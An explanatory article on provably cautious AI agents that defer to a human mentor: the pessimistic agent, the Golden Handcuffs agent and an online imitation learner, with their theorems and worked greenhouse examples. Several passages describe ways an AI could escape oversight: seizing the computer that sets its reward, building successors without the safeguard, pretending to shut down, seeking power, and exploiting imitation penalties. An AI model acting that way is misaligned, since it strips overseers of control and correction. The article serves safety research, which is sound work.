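The proof first shows that every model in the credible set eventually predicts correctly what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour. Cohen and Hutter call this result the merging of top opinions and derive it from three facts about Bayesian updating.

The first is that the true model's weight does not approach 0. When the data come from the true model, the expected value of the reciprocal of its weight stays the same from one step to the next. The reciprocal therefore converges to a finite number with probability 1, which it could not do if the weight approached 0.

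The second comes from Hutter (2009), *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, which studies learners that always pick the hypothesis giving the shortest description of the data. Each model either loses all its weight in the limit or "merges" with the truth, meaning that the probabilities it gives to all future events, however distant, approach the true ones.

Cohen and Hutter prove the third themselves by showing that the limits of all the weights sum to 1. This means that weight can't keep moving to new models forever, even in an endless list. It might otherwise do so if, for example, one model predicted that the pump would fail on day 100, the next on day 101, and so on, with each gaining weight only until its day passed. A finite group of models therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and from some point on the credible set contains only models from that group. Each of them keeps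 some weight, so each merges with the truth.

The agent may still not identify the true model. Hutter compares a coin of fixed bias with one whose bias swings around the same value by ever smaller amounts. Which hypothesis is more probable may keep changing forever, but their predictions eventually become almost the same.

The agreement also covers only the actions actually taken by the agent or by the mentor acting for it. If nobody opens the vent on a freezing night, models A and C can both stay in the credible set and still make different predictions about what would happen if someone did.

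### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, infinitely often, the mentor could earn at least 0.1 more than the agent from the same position. The true world model and the true mentor model both keep some weight, so on each such occasion the agent has some minimum chance of drawing both. It also has some chance of drawing a small margin Z. Its chance of asking therefore stays above a fixed level, and it keeps seeing the mentor's next action.

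The models in the credible set thus come to predict the result of that action. If the mentor's advantage came from that step, copying the mentor for one step would have a better worst case than the agent's own policy. But the agent has already picked the policy with the best worst case, so the advantage must come from later steps. The same reasoning then applies to the second step, the third, and so on.

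Because of discounting, the advantage can't keep moving further into the future. With γ = 0.99, the rewards from 230 steps ahead onwards are worth less than 0.1 in total, so they can't supply the missing advantage, and the supposition must be false.

It follows that the agent asks the mentor less and less often. In the limit, a finite number of pairs of world model and mentor model have nearly all the weight, and none of them can keep giving the mentor a fixed advantage over the agent's worst case. As any advantage shrinks, it becomes less likely to exceed the random margin required for a query.

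The mentor does the exploring that the agent avoids. If the gardener opens the vent one freezing night and the plants survive, model C loses weight and the machine may start opening the vent itself. But if she never opens it, the machine may never gain the benefit, because the theorem guarantees only that it will match her.

### No rate and no limit on the total

Neither result shows how long the agent will take. The agent could also ask infinitely many times even if its probability of asking tends to 0. If the probability at step t were 1/t, the agent would ask about 14 times in the first million steps, and if it were 1/ln t, about 79,000 times. Both probabilities tend to 0, but in both cases the expected number of queries grows without limit. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote in a comment on the online introduction that the agent queries the mentor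 "finitely many times", but the theorem does not establish this.

The proof suggests that learning could be very slow. To see all of a multi-step plan, the agent may have to ask at every step, and it makes a separate random decision each time about whether to ask. At the 13% chance in the vent example, it would see all of a five-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

It is also hard to guarantee how fast an agent will learn when it considers a very broad set of world models. Hutter illustrates this with two hypotheses, that a sequence is all ones and that it switches to zeros after n ones. If the second is true, the data cannot reveal it before the switch, and n can be arbitrarily large. Leike and colleagues consider concrete convergence rates "likely impossible" for such large classes. Ebtekar and Cohen add that, under a prior over all computable environments, an agent's confidence that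 something will never happen may grow more slowly than any computable function.

When a Bayesian learner predicts a small number of steps h ahead, its total expected error over all time is at most h × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true model. With daily steps, a one-week horizon and a prior weight of one in a thousand, this limit is about 48, while the error on any one occasion can be at most 2. But the limit covers only predictions about the agent's actual behaviour, and a comparison with the mentor depends on what would happen if the mentor took over.

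In 2020, Cohen and Hutter knew of no other finite-time performance bounds for agents in fully general environments, though Ebtekar and Cohen have since proved a rate for a different agent. Cohen expects a higher β to also make the pessimistic agent wait for more observations before it starts to act, and he is unsure how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to be safe.

### Outperforming a mentor who flips a coin

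Cohen and Hutter found a simple example in which the agent remains distinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. The agent can choose heads, which always earns a reward of 1, or tails, which always earns ½. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so the mentor's value is ¾.

The agent must eventually match this value with a deterministic policy. Suppose it plays tails and then alternates between heads and tails. With γ = 0.9, this has a value of about 0.737, because the lower reward always comes first and discounting gives early rewards more weight. To reach ¾, the agent has to follow each tails with enough heads, soon enough, to give heads a majority. Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that, with probability 1, the long-run share of heads stays above one half, whatever the value of β. For γ = 0.9, their argument implies a share of at least 51%. It doesn't prove that the agent will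 eventually play only heads.

Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument about mentors in more complex environments. They ask how often people fail to notice or exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given the evidence those people have. They hesitantly answer "very often", and they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit many such patterns, which would give it an advantage over a program that only imitates the mentor.

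The same example shows a limit on what pessimism can guarantee. An observer might try to tell whether the actions come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor picks every action, the observer has only a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain of the bias, but if the agent picks them, the observer is sure to reach that certainty eventually. An event that is improbable under the mentor can therefore be certain under the agent, however high β is. More heads do no harm, but suppose the gardener skips a safety check one night in a hundred, and skipping it earns slightly more reward. Once the machine has seen her do this often enough to predict the result, it may skip the check every night.

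## How the pessimistic agent limits unprecedented harm

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, "Probably Respecting Precedent", limits the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event.

An event E is a set of histories that each end with an action, and it happens when an action turns the current history into a member of the set. "The vent opens while the outside thermometer reads below zero" is an event, and so is "the machine turns on the water for the hundredth time". Let μ be the true world model, w(μ) its prior weight, and c_E a positive number that depends on the event. The theorem assumes realizability and a sufficiently broad class of world models. With probability at least

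1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time, however long it runs. If E ever happens, the mentor chose the action that first made it happen. The probability approaches 1 as β does.

### A rival that predicts ruin

For any event E, Cohen and Hutter construct a rival world model, μ_E, that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. In the earlier greenhouse example, suppose that model A is true and that model C differs from it only in what it predicts after the vent opens on a freezing night. Then C is A's rival for that event.

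No data can distinguish the two models before E happens, so the ratio of their weights, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ), stays at its prior value. If A starts with a weight of 0.90 and C with 0.02, C has one forty-fifth of A's weight, and still does after ten thousand nights with the vent shut.

The models in the credible set have a total weight above β, so those outside it have a total weight below 1 − β. A rival whose weight exceeds 1 − β must therefore be in the set. While the rival is in the set, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that policy. If none does, the zero condition applies and the agent asks the mentor. The agent does not cause E by its own choice in either case.

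### Why the true model keeps enough weight

The rival's weight is always c_E times that of μ, so the rival could drop out of the credible set if μ lost too much weight. μ can lose that much by bad luck, because a wrong model sometimes predicts better than the true one for a while. The proof therefore needs a limit on how far the weight of μ is likely to fall.

Cohen and Hutter again use the fact that the reciprocal of the true model's weight is a martingale, so its expected value stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose two models start with a weight of one half each, and the true one gives frost tonight a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. The reciprocal starts at 2. If frost comes, the true model's weight rises to 0.8 and the reciprocal falls to 1.25. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.2 and the reciprocal rises to 5. The expected value is still 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2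 × 5 = 2.

A martingale that is never negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value, a result called Doob's inequality. Cohen and Hutter explain that if the chance were higher, someone could buy a share in the martingale, sell it only once it had risen by a factor of c, and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

The true model therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior weight. This bound covers all steps together, so it doesn't grow as the agent runs for longer. It also holds for every policy, so the agent can't exceed it by choosing different actions. Setting c to c_E w(μ)/(1 − β), the factor by which the weight of μ must shrink before the rival can leave the credible set, gives the formula in the theorem.

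### How close to 1 β has to be

Suppose that w(μ) and c_E are both 10^-3 and the designers will tolerate a 1% chance of failure. Then (1 − β)/10^-6 must be at most 0.01, so 1 − β must be at most 10^-8 and β at least 0.99999999. The rival starts with a weight of one in a million, and this β keeps it in the credible set even if it loses almost 99% of that weight.

The product c_E w(μ) is the rival's prior weight, and the bound guarantees nothing unless 1 − β is smaller than that weight. With β = 0.99 and the same weights, the formula gives 1 − 10,000, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. A lower β is enough in the three-model greenhouse because C starts at 0.02. There, β = 0.99 guarantees a probability of only 50%, while β = 0.9998 guarantees 99%.

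Cohen and Hutter consider the factor w(μ) less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could choose all the actions for the first N steps, and the designers could use the resulting posterior as the agent's new prior. If this raised w(μ) from 10^-3 to 0.5, 1 − β could be 5 × 10^-6, 500 times its previous value. Ebtekar and Cohen still consider the bound's dependence on the environment's complexity a weakness, and their own agent's bound avoids it.

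Mentor-led steps don't change c_E, however, because the ratio between μ and its rival can't change before E happens. Even with w(μ) close to 1, 1 − β could be no larger than about 10^-5 in this example. The rivals for all the other events that the mentor never causes also keep their ratios to μ, which limits how large w(μ) can become. If the mentor causes E during those first N steps, the guarantee for E no longer holds.

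c_E depends on how complicated the event E is. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, c_E = 10^-3 allows only about ten extra bits for describing E and switching the reward to 0. In the online introduction to Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen notes that a more complicated event requires a higher β.

### Events that nobody has described

The agent doesn't use a definition of E. Its hypothesis class contains every world model within certain computational limits, including the rival, so nobody has to write the rival down or even think of the event. Cohen's example of such an event is "Everyone is probably about to be dead." A designer can't define that event as a set of histories, but Cohen thinks an upper bound on how hard it is to compute is enough.

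A single β can also cover many events. In the numerical example, β covers every event with a c_E of at least 10^-3 as long as the true model keeps more than a hundredth of its prior weight. The 1% chance of failure therefore applies to all those events together, so designers don't have to add up a separate risk for each. To choose β, they still need a lower bound on the rivals' prior weights, and those weights depend on the true environment, which they don't know.

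The computational limits matter because the rival needs more computation than μ. It simulates the true world and also checks at every step whether E has just happened. Cohen and Hutter's class contains all world models that stay within chosen limits on time and memory. If a model may use time of order t³ for its first t steps, each check may take time of order t², because t such checks take about t³ in total. If the class allows any polynomial amount of time, each check may take any polynomial amount too. An event that is harder to check may have no rival in the class, and then the theorem gives no protection against it.

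A broader class covers more events but makes the agent harder to compute, so a practical version would have to take shortcuts. The most obvious shortcut is to ignore very improbable models, but that would remove the rival models that the proof relies on. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) uses a counterexample based on Ebtekar and Cohen's agent to show that an approximation isn't guaranteed to avoid the event just because it agrees with the ideal agent about when to defer.

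### Actions the mentor would never take

Cohen and Hutter apply the theorem to the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability 0 in that situation. The mentor can't cause this event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it, so it probably never happens. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take goes to 0. The class must again contain the rival, so working out which actions the mentor would never take can't require too much computation.

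"Never" is a strict condition, and a human mentor may fail to meet it for many actions. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the gardener would leave the heater's fuel valve open overnight, the corollary doesn't cover that action. The original theorem still does, but only until she first makes that mistake.

A more common way to keep an agent close to a trusted person, used in training language models, is to train a model to predict the person and penalise the agent for departing from its predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fixed ratio between models makes this method less safe. For every model of the person, a Bayesian predictor also considers an altered copy that behaves identically until some event E happens and then pursues reward by any means. Because the two make the same predictions before E, no data from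 that period can reduce the copy's share. If that share is a thousandth, an agent that starts behaving like the copy after E incurs a total penalty of only about ten bits, however long it continues and however careful the person was. A small weight on an alarming hypothesis makes the pessimistic agent cautious because it plans for the worst case, but an agent that maximises reward under a penalty can exploit that weight.

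### After the first time

The rival model predicts a reward of 0 once E has happened, so the next positive reward permanently reduces its weight to zero. Rohin Shah illustrates this with a big red button, which the agent will probably never push unless it has seen the mentor push it. Once the mentor has pushed it, the theorem for this event doesn't limit how often the agent pushes it. If the first push did serious harm that the rewards didn't reflect, the agent has learned only that pushing the button is compatible with good rewards.

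Related events can still provide some protection. "The button goes down for the second time" is also an event, and its rival predicts normal rewards until then. If the gardener opens the vent at −1 °C and the plants survive, "the vent opens below −10 °C" is still unprecedented. These narrower events usually take longer to describe, so their rivals start with less weight and need a higher β to be in the credible set. How much a single precedent permits therefore depends on which narrower rivals are still in that set. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound for their agent explicitly covers repeats, and the protection weakens with each occurrence.

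### Harm that the mentor completes

The theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does, and whether a person can be trusted with that exemption is a separate question. But the exemption also covers some harm that the agent is largely responsible for, because the theorem's limit depends only on who takes the final action.

The coin-flipping example shows how this can happen. The observer becoming 99% certain of a bias towards heads is an event, so the precedent theorem applies to it. This event is sure to happen under the agent, so if β is high enough, the mentor very probably makes the toss that takes the observer past 99%. The mentor's coin lands heads, as it does half the time, and this toss is decisive mostly because of the agent's earlier choices.

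The same thing could happen with a disaster. Suppose the greenhouse machine can commit itself irrevocably to a plan that earns 0.9 a day for 100 days, after which every action causes E. With γ = 0.99, this plan has a worst-case value of 0.9 × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 0.57, even if the rival is in the credible set. That is more than the 0.5 the familiar alternative is worth, so the machine may commit to the plan. On the last day, every option has a worst case of 0, so the machine asks the gardener, who has no safe action left. The theorem still holds because the gardener takes the action that causes E.

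Cohen answers that "the agent takes an action that eventually causes E with probability at least p" is itself an event, and it happens as soon as the agent takes that action. The theorem therefore applies at the time of the action. But to check for this event, the rival may have to forecast an action's consequences far into the future, which can be much harder than checking for E, and Cohen acknowledges that the event may fall outside E's complexity class. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a related concern about their own agent. Their guarantee depends on mentors who never cause the bad event, and they ask how feasible this is when a mentor inherits the results of others' actions.

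### Good novelties

Cohen and Hutter's construction works for every event within the limits, so it produces a rival world model for the first cure of a plant disease just as it does for the first fire. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent also doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. An agent with a strong enough guarantee against causing an outcome beyond any mentor's ability can't achieve that outcome either. For example, if no gardener has ever harvested 100 kilograms in a season, a sufficiently pessimistic machine will harvest less than that.

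The agent cannot avoid some new events, such as the millionth step. This event is very simple, and the rival world model for it predicts that all rewards will stop at that step, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns a steady 0.5 has a worst-case value of about 0.05 ten steps beforehand, so the agent becomes more likely to ask the mentor. At the millionth step the worst-case value is 0, and the agent is certain to ask. The mentor then acts, and the positive reward that follows refutes the rival model.

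Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events keep happening for the first time. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. For a fixed β, only a finite number of rival world models can ever have enough weight to make the agent ask the mentor, so these queries eventually stop, but that may take an extremely long time.

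A reader of Cohen and Hutter's online introduction objected that extreme circumstances can't make such an agent take extreme action. This is true of the agent acting alone. If nobody has ever flooded the floor, the machine won't do it to save the plants when the building next door catches fire. But "the first action after a fire alarm" is also an event, and every option causes it. If the rival model for that event is in the credible set, the machine will hand control to the gardener, who is free to flood the floor, though this only helps if she can respond in time.

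Shah thinks people underrate how much safety could come from preventing AI systems from doing drastic things in new situations. But he doubts that a method that ignores what people value can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques. Cohen and Hutter's hope that the agent will outperform its mentor depends on the agent finding better ways to combine familiar actions. A higher β makes this harder, because more of the new combinations then count as unprecedented events for which the credible set contains rival world models.

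Cohen expects a much lower β to prevent at least one important kind of harm. Suppose the greenhouse machine has two explanations for its daily score. Either the score reflects the owner's satisfaction, or it is whatever number somebody types into a certain computer. Both explanations predict the same scores as long as nobody tampers with the computer, so ordinary experience doesn't change the ratio of their weights. An agent that mainly believed the second explanation might seize the computer. But if the first has a weight of 10%, any β above 0.9 keeps it in the credible set, and under that explanation seizing the computer would earn a low score because it would displease the owner.

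This β is far lower than 0.99999999, but the argument is informal and assumes that the benign explanation has substantial weight. The theorem requires only that a rival have some positive weight and that β be high enough to include it. Cohen and Hutter give less credence to the informal argument than to the worry that an agent might seize control of its rewards, and they think a more rigorous argument is needed.

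## A simpler agent that expects very large losses in new situations

Choosing β for the pessimistic agent requires a lower bound on weights that depend on the true environment. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, from April 2026, instead averages over all its world models in the ordinary Bayesian way, with no β or credible set. Its caution comes from a single change to the prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's world models also predict rewards of −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designers.

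Ebtekar and Cohen call the method "Golden Handcuffs", a phrase for pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving. An agent that already earns 0.5 per step can gain at most another 0.5 per step by trying something new. If L is a million, it will refuse anything new that it thinks has more than about a one in two million chance of leading to a reward of −L forever.

In the three-model greenhouse, suppose that model C, with a weight of 0.02, predicts −L forever once the vent opens on a freezing night. Opening the vent then has an expected value of 0.874 − 0.02L, against 0.5 for keeping it shut. The machine opens the vent if L = 10, when the value is 0.674, but keeps it shut if L = 100, when the value is about −1.13. This choice depends on C's exact weight, unlike the pessimistic agent's choice once C was in the credible set. If C were half as probable, L would have to be twice as large to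 have the same effect.

### The algorithm

There can be several mentors. At each step t:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a stretch of control, that mentor picks the action.
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3), a new stretch begins. The agent picks a mentor at random, who then controls the next ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If no stretch begins, the agent calculates the highest expected value that any policy could achieve. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor picks the action.
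4. If it is above −1, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected value.

The third rule is the safety trigger. Since true rewards are never negative, a predicted value of −1 can come only from world models that predict −L. Suppose the heater has failed, C predicts −100 whatever the machine does, and the other two models predict 0.5. The best available value is then 0.98 × 0.5 − 2 = −1.51, so the gardener takes over.

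Exploration comes from the random stretches of mentor control. The mentor keeps control until later rewards carry little weight, so the agent sees long plans in full, unlike with the pessimistic agent's separate queries. With γ = 0.99 and t = 10^6, the rewards after a stretch ends make up about a tenth of the total discounted weight.

### How much work the mentors do

The figures below are calculated from Ebtekar and Cohen's formulas with γ = 0.99, and are not results that they report. The calculations leave out the safety trigger.

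| | Around t = 10^6 | Around t = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a stretch begins at a free step | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Length of a stretch | 230 steps | 461 steps |
| Average wait between stretches | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
| Share of steps that mentors control | about 70% | about 4% |

The share tends to 0, as the theory requires, but at one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days and 10^12 steps take about 32,000 years. A larger γ makes the stretches even longer.

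The safety trigger adds a number of queries that stays finite however long the agent runs. If w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, the expected number of steps at which the trigger applies is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)).

The reason is that models that cause a false alarm lose weight to the true model when the negative rewards they predicted don't come. To bring the predicted value down to −1, these models must give negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, averaged over the future with discounting. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected total of these averaged probabilities over the agent's life is at most ln(1/w(μ))/(1 − γ). Each alarm adds at least 1/L to that total, which gives the formula.

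Suppose that L = 2^20, or about a million, and that the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, so that w(μ) = 2^−100. The upper limit is then about 7 × 10^9 queries, which would take a mentor 230 years to answer at one per second. The actual number could be much smaller. The limit grows in direct proportion to L, but only slowly with the complexity of the environment. For example, a 200-bit environment would only double it.

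### Keeping up with the best mentor

Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret bound by using a more modest comparison. At each step, they compare the agent's value with the best mentor's value starting from the agent's current situation. As with the pessimistic agent, this comparison ignores any value the agent has already lost.

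The theorem bounds the sum of the squared gaps over the first T steps by an order of T^(2/3) ln T. The number of steps on which some mentor would do better by at least a fixed margin ε therefore grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The sum of the unsquared gaps has a weaker bound of about T^(5/6), which is still sublinear. The agent doesn't need to know which mentor is best or to model the mentors, but it must have some minimum chance of picking each mentor in the comparison.

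The proof starts from the limit on a Bayesian agent's total error in predicting the results of its own behaviour, which here includes the random stretches under a mentor. If the agent were badly wrong about what happens under a mentor, it would also be somewhat wrong about its own future, because a stretch might begin at the next step. Its errors about mentors must therefore shrink too. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest predicted value, it can fall short of a mentor only through prediction errors or through the stretches themselves. The exponent −1/3 is a compromise, because more frequent stretches make the agent rely more on mentors, but rarer ones make it learn about them more slowly.

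Having a rate improves on the pessimistic agent's purely asymptotic results, but the constants are enormous. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is informative only once it is below T. With one mentor, γ = 0.99 and the same values of L and w(μ) as before, that takes about 3 × 10^43 steps. The agent could perform far better than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this within any practical time.

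### Measuring how special a moment is

The safety result needs to define when a moment is new in a simple way. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, use the example of telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. "Take exit N" needs more digits as N grows, but "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short even if the bridge is a thousand kilometres away. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't recognise that exit when she reaches it.

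The stopping complexity of a history is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and stops exactly at its end, without seeing what comes next. In the greenhouse, "stop when the vent first opens below zero" is a short program whether this happens on day 3 or day 3,000. If the history ends late in the record at a moment when nothing distinctive happens, the program may have to include the step number.

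The idea goes back to *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016), which describes a law of nature by the sequences of observations it forbids. The moment when the data first break a simple law has a low stopping complexity. In Andreev and colleagues' version of the measure, fewer than 2^n moments in any one history can have a complexity below n, so fewer than 1,024 can be below 10 bits, however long the history is. An agent can therefore treat every low-complexity moment as dangerous without being alarmed forever.

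### The safety guarantee

Let E be an event that a program can recognise, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent never causes E by its own choice until a mentor has caused it.

The proof for the pessimistic agent uses a single rival world model, the altered copy of the true model. In this proof, every program that fits the history has rivals that behave identically to it until a second, watching program stops, after which they give −L forever. The prior gives short watching programs high weight, so when stopping complexity is low, these rivals together hold a substantial share of the total weight. If an action would complete E for the first time, that share is at least about 2^−(K(E)+C), which, multiplied by L, is enough to bring the predicted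 value down to −1. The agent therefore takes a different action if it has a good enough one, and otherwise a mentor takes over.

The argument covers the rivals of all the programs at once, so it doesn't involve the true environment. The condition on L therefore doesn't contain w(μ), and the safety result has no failure probability. The safety result also doesn't require realizability, which is needed only for the regret bound and the limit on queries. Safety without realizability is an advantage because an agent can't itself check whether its hypothesis class contains the true environment.

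The trigger also responds to simple events that the agent didn't cause. If somebody types a false score into the greenhouse computer for the first time, and a short program could recognise this from the agent's observations, a mentor chooses the next action. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the mentor could then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down.

A larger L extends the protection to repeats of E. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L × 2^−(K(E)+C). If L is 1,024 times the minimum, the agent can't cause any of the first 37 occurrences. After that, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing E.

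The same formula also implies, though Ebtekar and Cohen don't spell this out, that mentors must choose every action until t is large enough, because "the agent takes a step" is a very simple event and step t is its tth occurrence. If designers set L to the minimum for an event that takes 20 more bits to describe than "the agent takes a step", mentors control roughly the first 6,500 steps. If the difference is 40 bits, they control the first 1.2 billion. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text, which is very little for describing a disaster. These figures are minimums, unlike the upper limits on queries, so a tighter proof can't reduce them for the same L.

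### Compared with the pessimistic agent

The newer agent is simpler because it needs neither a credible set nor randomly drawn models, and it handles complex environments better. Suppose w(μ) is 2^−100, E's rival takes another 20 bits to describe, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. The pessimistic agent's formula then requires a β within 10^−38 of 1, unless a long period of mentor-led steps first raises the true model's weight. For Golden Handcuffs, an L of about a million is enough if K(E) + C is 20.

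Complicated events are still a problem for both agents. Each extra bit in the description of E halves the permitted distance between β and 1 and doubles L. If K(E) + C were 100 instead of 20, the limit on safety-triggered queries would rise from 7 × 10^9 to about 9 × 10^33.

As defined, the Golden Handcuffs agent is also incomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen think designers could restrict it to events that a fast program can recognise, as Cohen and Hutter did, but the result would still be very slow. They also say only experiments can show whether some value of L makes an agent both safe and useful. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors for beneficial actions that no current mentor would take, if formal verification could first prove those mentors safe.

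### Successors without the safeguard

The last problem Ebtekar and Cohen raise is that the agent might build a successor without Golden Handcuffs. Suppose the greenhouse machine writes a small program to run the vents and gives it neither the −L models nor the override. When the machine's trigger later gives the gardener control of the machine, the program still keeps opening the vents.

The agent plans as though it would never yield to a mentor, so it has no reason to build anything to avoid being overridden. It may still build a successor simply because a helper is useful. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this agent with one that plans as though its off button did nothing. That agent has no reason to guard the button, but it may learn that its operators would scrap it for ignoring the button, and so pretend to shut down when they press it. This would leave it vulnerable, and it might seek power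 to protect itself. Ebtekar and Cohen expect an internal trigger to be more robust.

Researchers recognised the problem long before this agent was proposed. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues required that an agent build sub-agents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands. They doubted that designers could ensure this by penalising the agent for building others without a shutdown button, because an agent that still had a motive to build them would look for a method the penalty didn't cover.

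*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) nevertheless combines a penalty with a change to the agent's motives. The agent can refuse any correction to itself or its descendants. Its reward for each action is the value it would expect if it refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting correction. It therefore loses nothing by making its descendants correctable. The penalty applies to actions that create uncorrectable agents, and is larger than any difference in value between actions. Hudson proves that agents with the resulting goal pass correctability on to each new generation, without losing performance before anyone requests a correction.

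The theorem assumes that the designers know which actions create uncorrectable agents. Hudson does not fully define these actions, but suggests for now counting any action that trains a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. The greenhouse machine's vent program would not count. Hudson's experiments tested whether agents accept shutdown and changes of goal, and none involved successors.

Ebtekar and Cohen's corollary covers only events that a program can always recognise, and "the agent starts an unsafe successor" may not be one. The event has to single out unsafe programs, because the gardener has probably installed software before, so "the agent starts a program" already has a precedent. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no program can decide, for every agent that an adversary has modified, whether it will ever resist correction. The same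 difficulty arises for successors if the machine can write arbitrary programs.

Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible over a limited number of steps. The corollary might therefore cover an event such as "the agent starts a program that will resist correction within a thousand steps". But a program that recognises this event would have to simulate both the successor and its surroundings, and every bit in the description of that simulation would double L.

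## Imitating the mentor and asking where models of the mentor disagree

The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent both pursue reward and rely on caution to keep them from being reckless. An agent can instead ignore reward and try to act as its mentor would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes such an agent. Its hypotheses are only about the mentor, so it needs no world models. When the credible hypotheses disagree about what she would do, it asks her.

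Earlier theory about imitation covered environments that restart, such as a driving simulator that supplies a new car after each crash. In an environment that never restarts, a small error can put an imitator in a situation its mentor would never have got into, where her past behaviour is a poor guide. Cohen and colleagues' imitator therefore has no separate training period and can keep asking its mentor as long as it runs.

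### The lowest credible probability

A number α between 0 and 1 sets how many mentor models the imitator takes seriously. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the posterior weight of every mentor model, using only the steps on which the mentor chose the action.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable. A model belongs to the credible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
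3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the credible set gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and queries the mentor with whatever probability is left over.

The third step resembles the pessimistic agent's worst-case choice over world models, but it applies to the probabilities of actions instead of the values of policies. Suppose the greenhouse machine has two models of what the gardener does on a warm evening.

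| Mentor model | Posterior weight | Probability that she waters | Probability that she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lowest of the two | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With α = 0.1, model B is in the credible set because 0.2 is more than a tenth of the combined weight. The machine waters with probability 0.4, waits with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability, 0.3.

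If the gardener waters when the machine asks, the weights become 0.875 and 0.125. If she waters again the next time, B's weight falls to about 0.075 and B leaves the set. The machine then copies A exactly and stops asking. If B was right, the machine can't find out, because it learns about the gardener only by asking.

A smaller α makes this error less likely. With α = 0.001, B would leave the set only after ten waterings in a row. In general, if the true mentor model has prior weight w, it stays in the credible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For model B, this lower bound is 50% with α = 0.1 and 99.5% with α = 0.001.

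The machine asks the gardener only when the models disagree about the probabilities, not whenever it can't predict what she will do. If both models gave watering a probability of 0.5, the machine would choose at random with that probability, as she does, without asking. The paper's online announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, also recommends this rule as a defence against deceptive hypotheses, which predict well until a wrong prediction would serve some other aim.

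Imitation also makes queries more informative, because the machine only has to learn what the gardener does, and every query shows it one of her choices.

### How often the imitator asks

Let θ be the probability of a query at a given step, and let A be the number of available actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

s = (A/α³) × (24/w + 12).

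The cube arises because the imitator sees only some of the mentor's choices. A standard kind of Bayesian argument limits the total squared disagreement among the credible models on the data the imitator sees. The imitator sees the mentor's choice with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ.

Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator may ask infinitely many times. But this bound, unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, gives a rate: the expected number of queries in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), so their share of all steps tends to 0.

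The constants are very large, though. Since α has to be well below w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, which allows a 1% chance of losing the true model, s is about 4.8 × 10^15. The limit on queries is informative only after that many steps, which would take about 150 million years at one step per second.

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible. As with the pessimistic agent, an initial period under the mentor's control could raise the true model's weight. If half the models assign high probability to one action and the other half to a different one, a single observation nearly doubles the true model's weight. But if each wrong model differs from the true one on only one step, this period may help very little.

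### Keeping rare events rare

Suppose the true mentor model is in the credible set, and the mentor would take some action with probability p. The imitator chooses that action itself with probability at most p, because it uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. It also asks the mentor with probability θ, and the mentor then takes the action with probability p. The total probability of the action is therefore at most (1 + θ)p.

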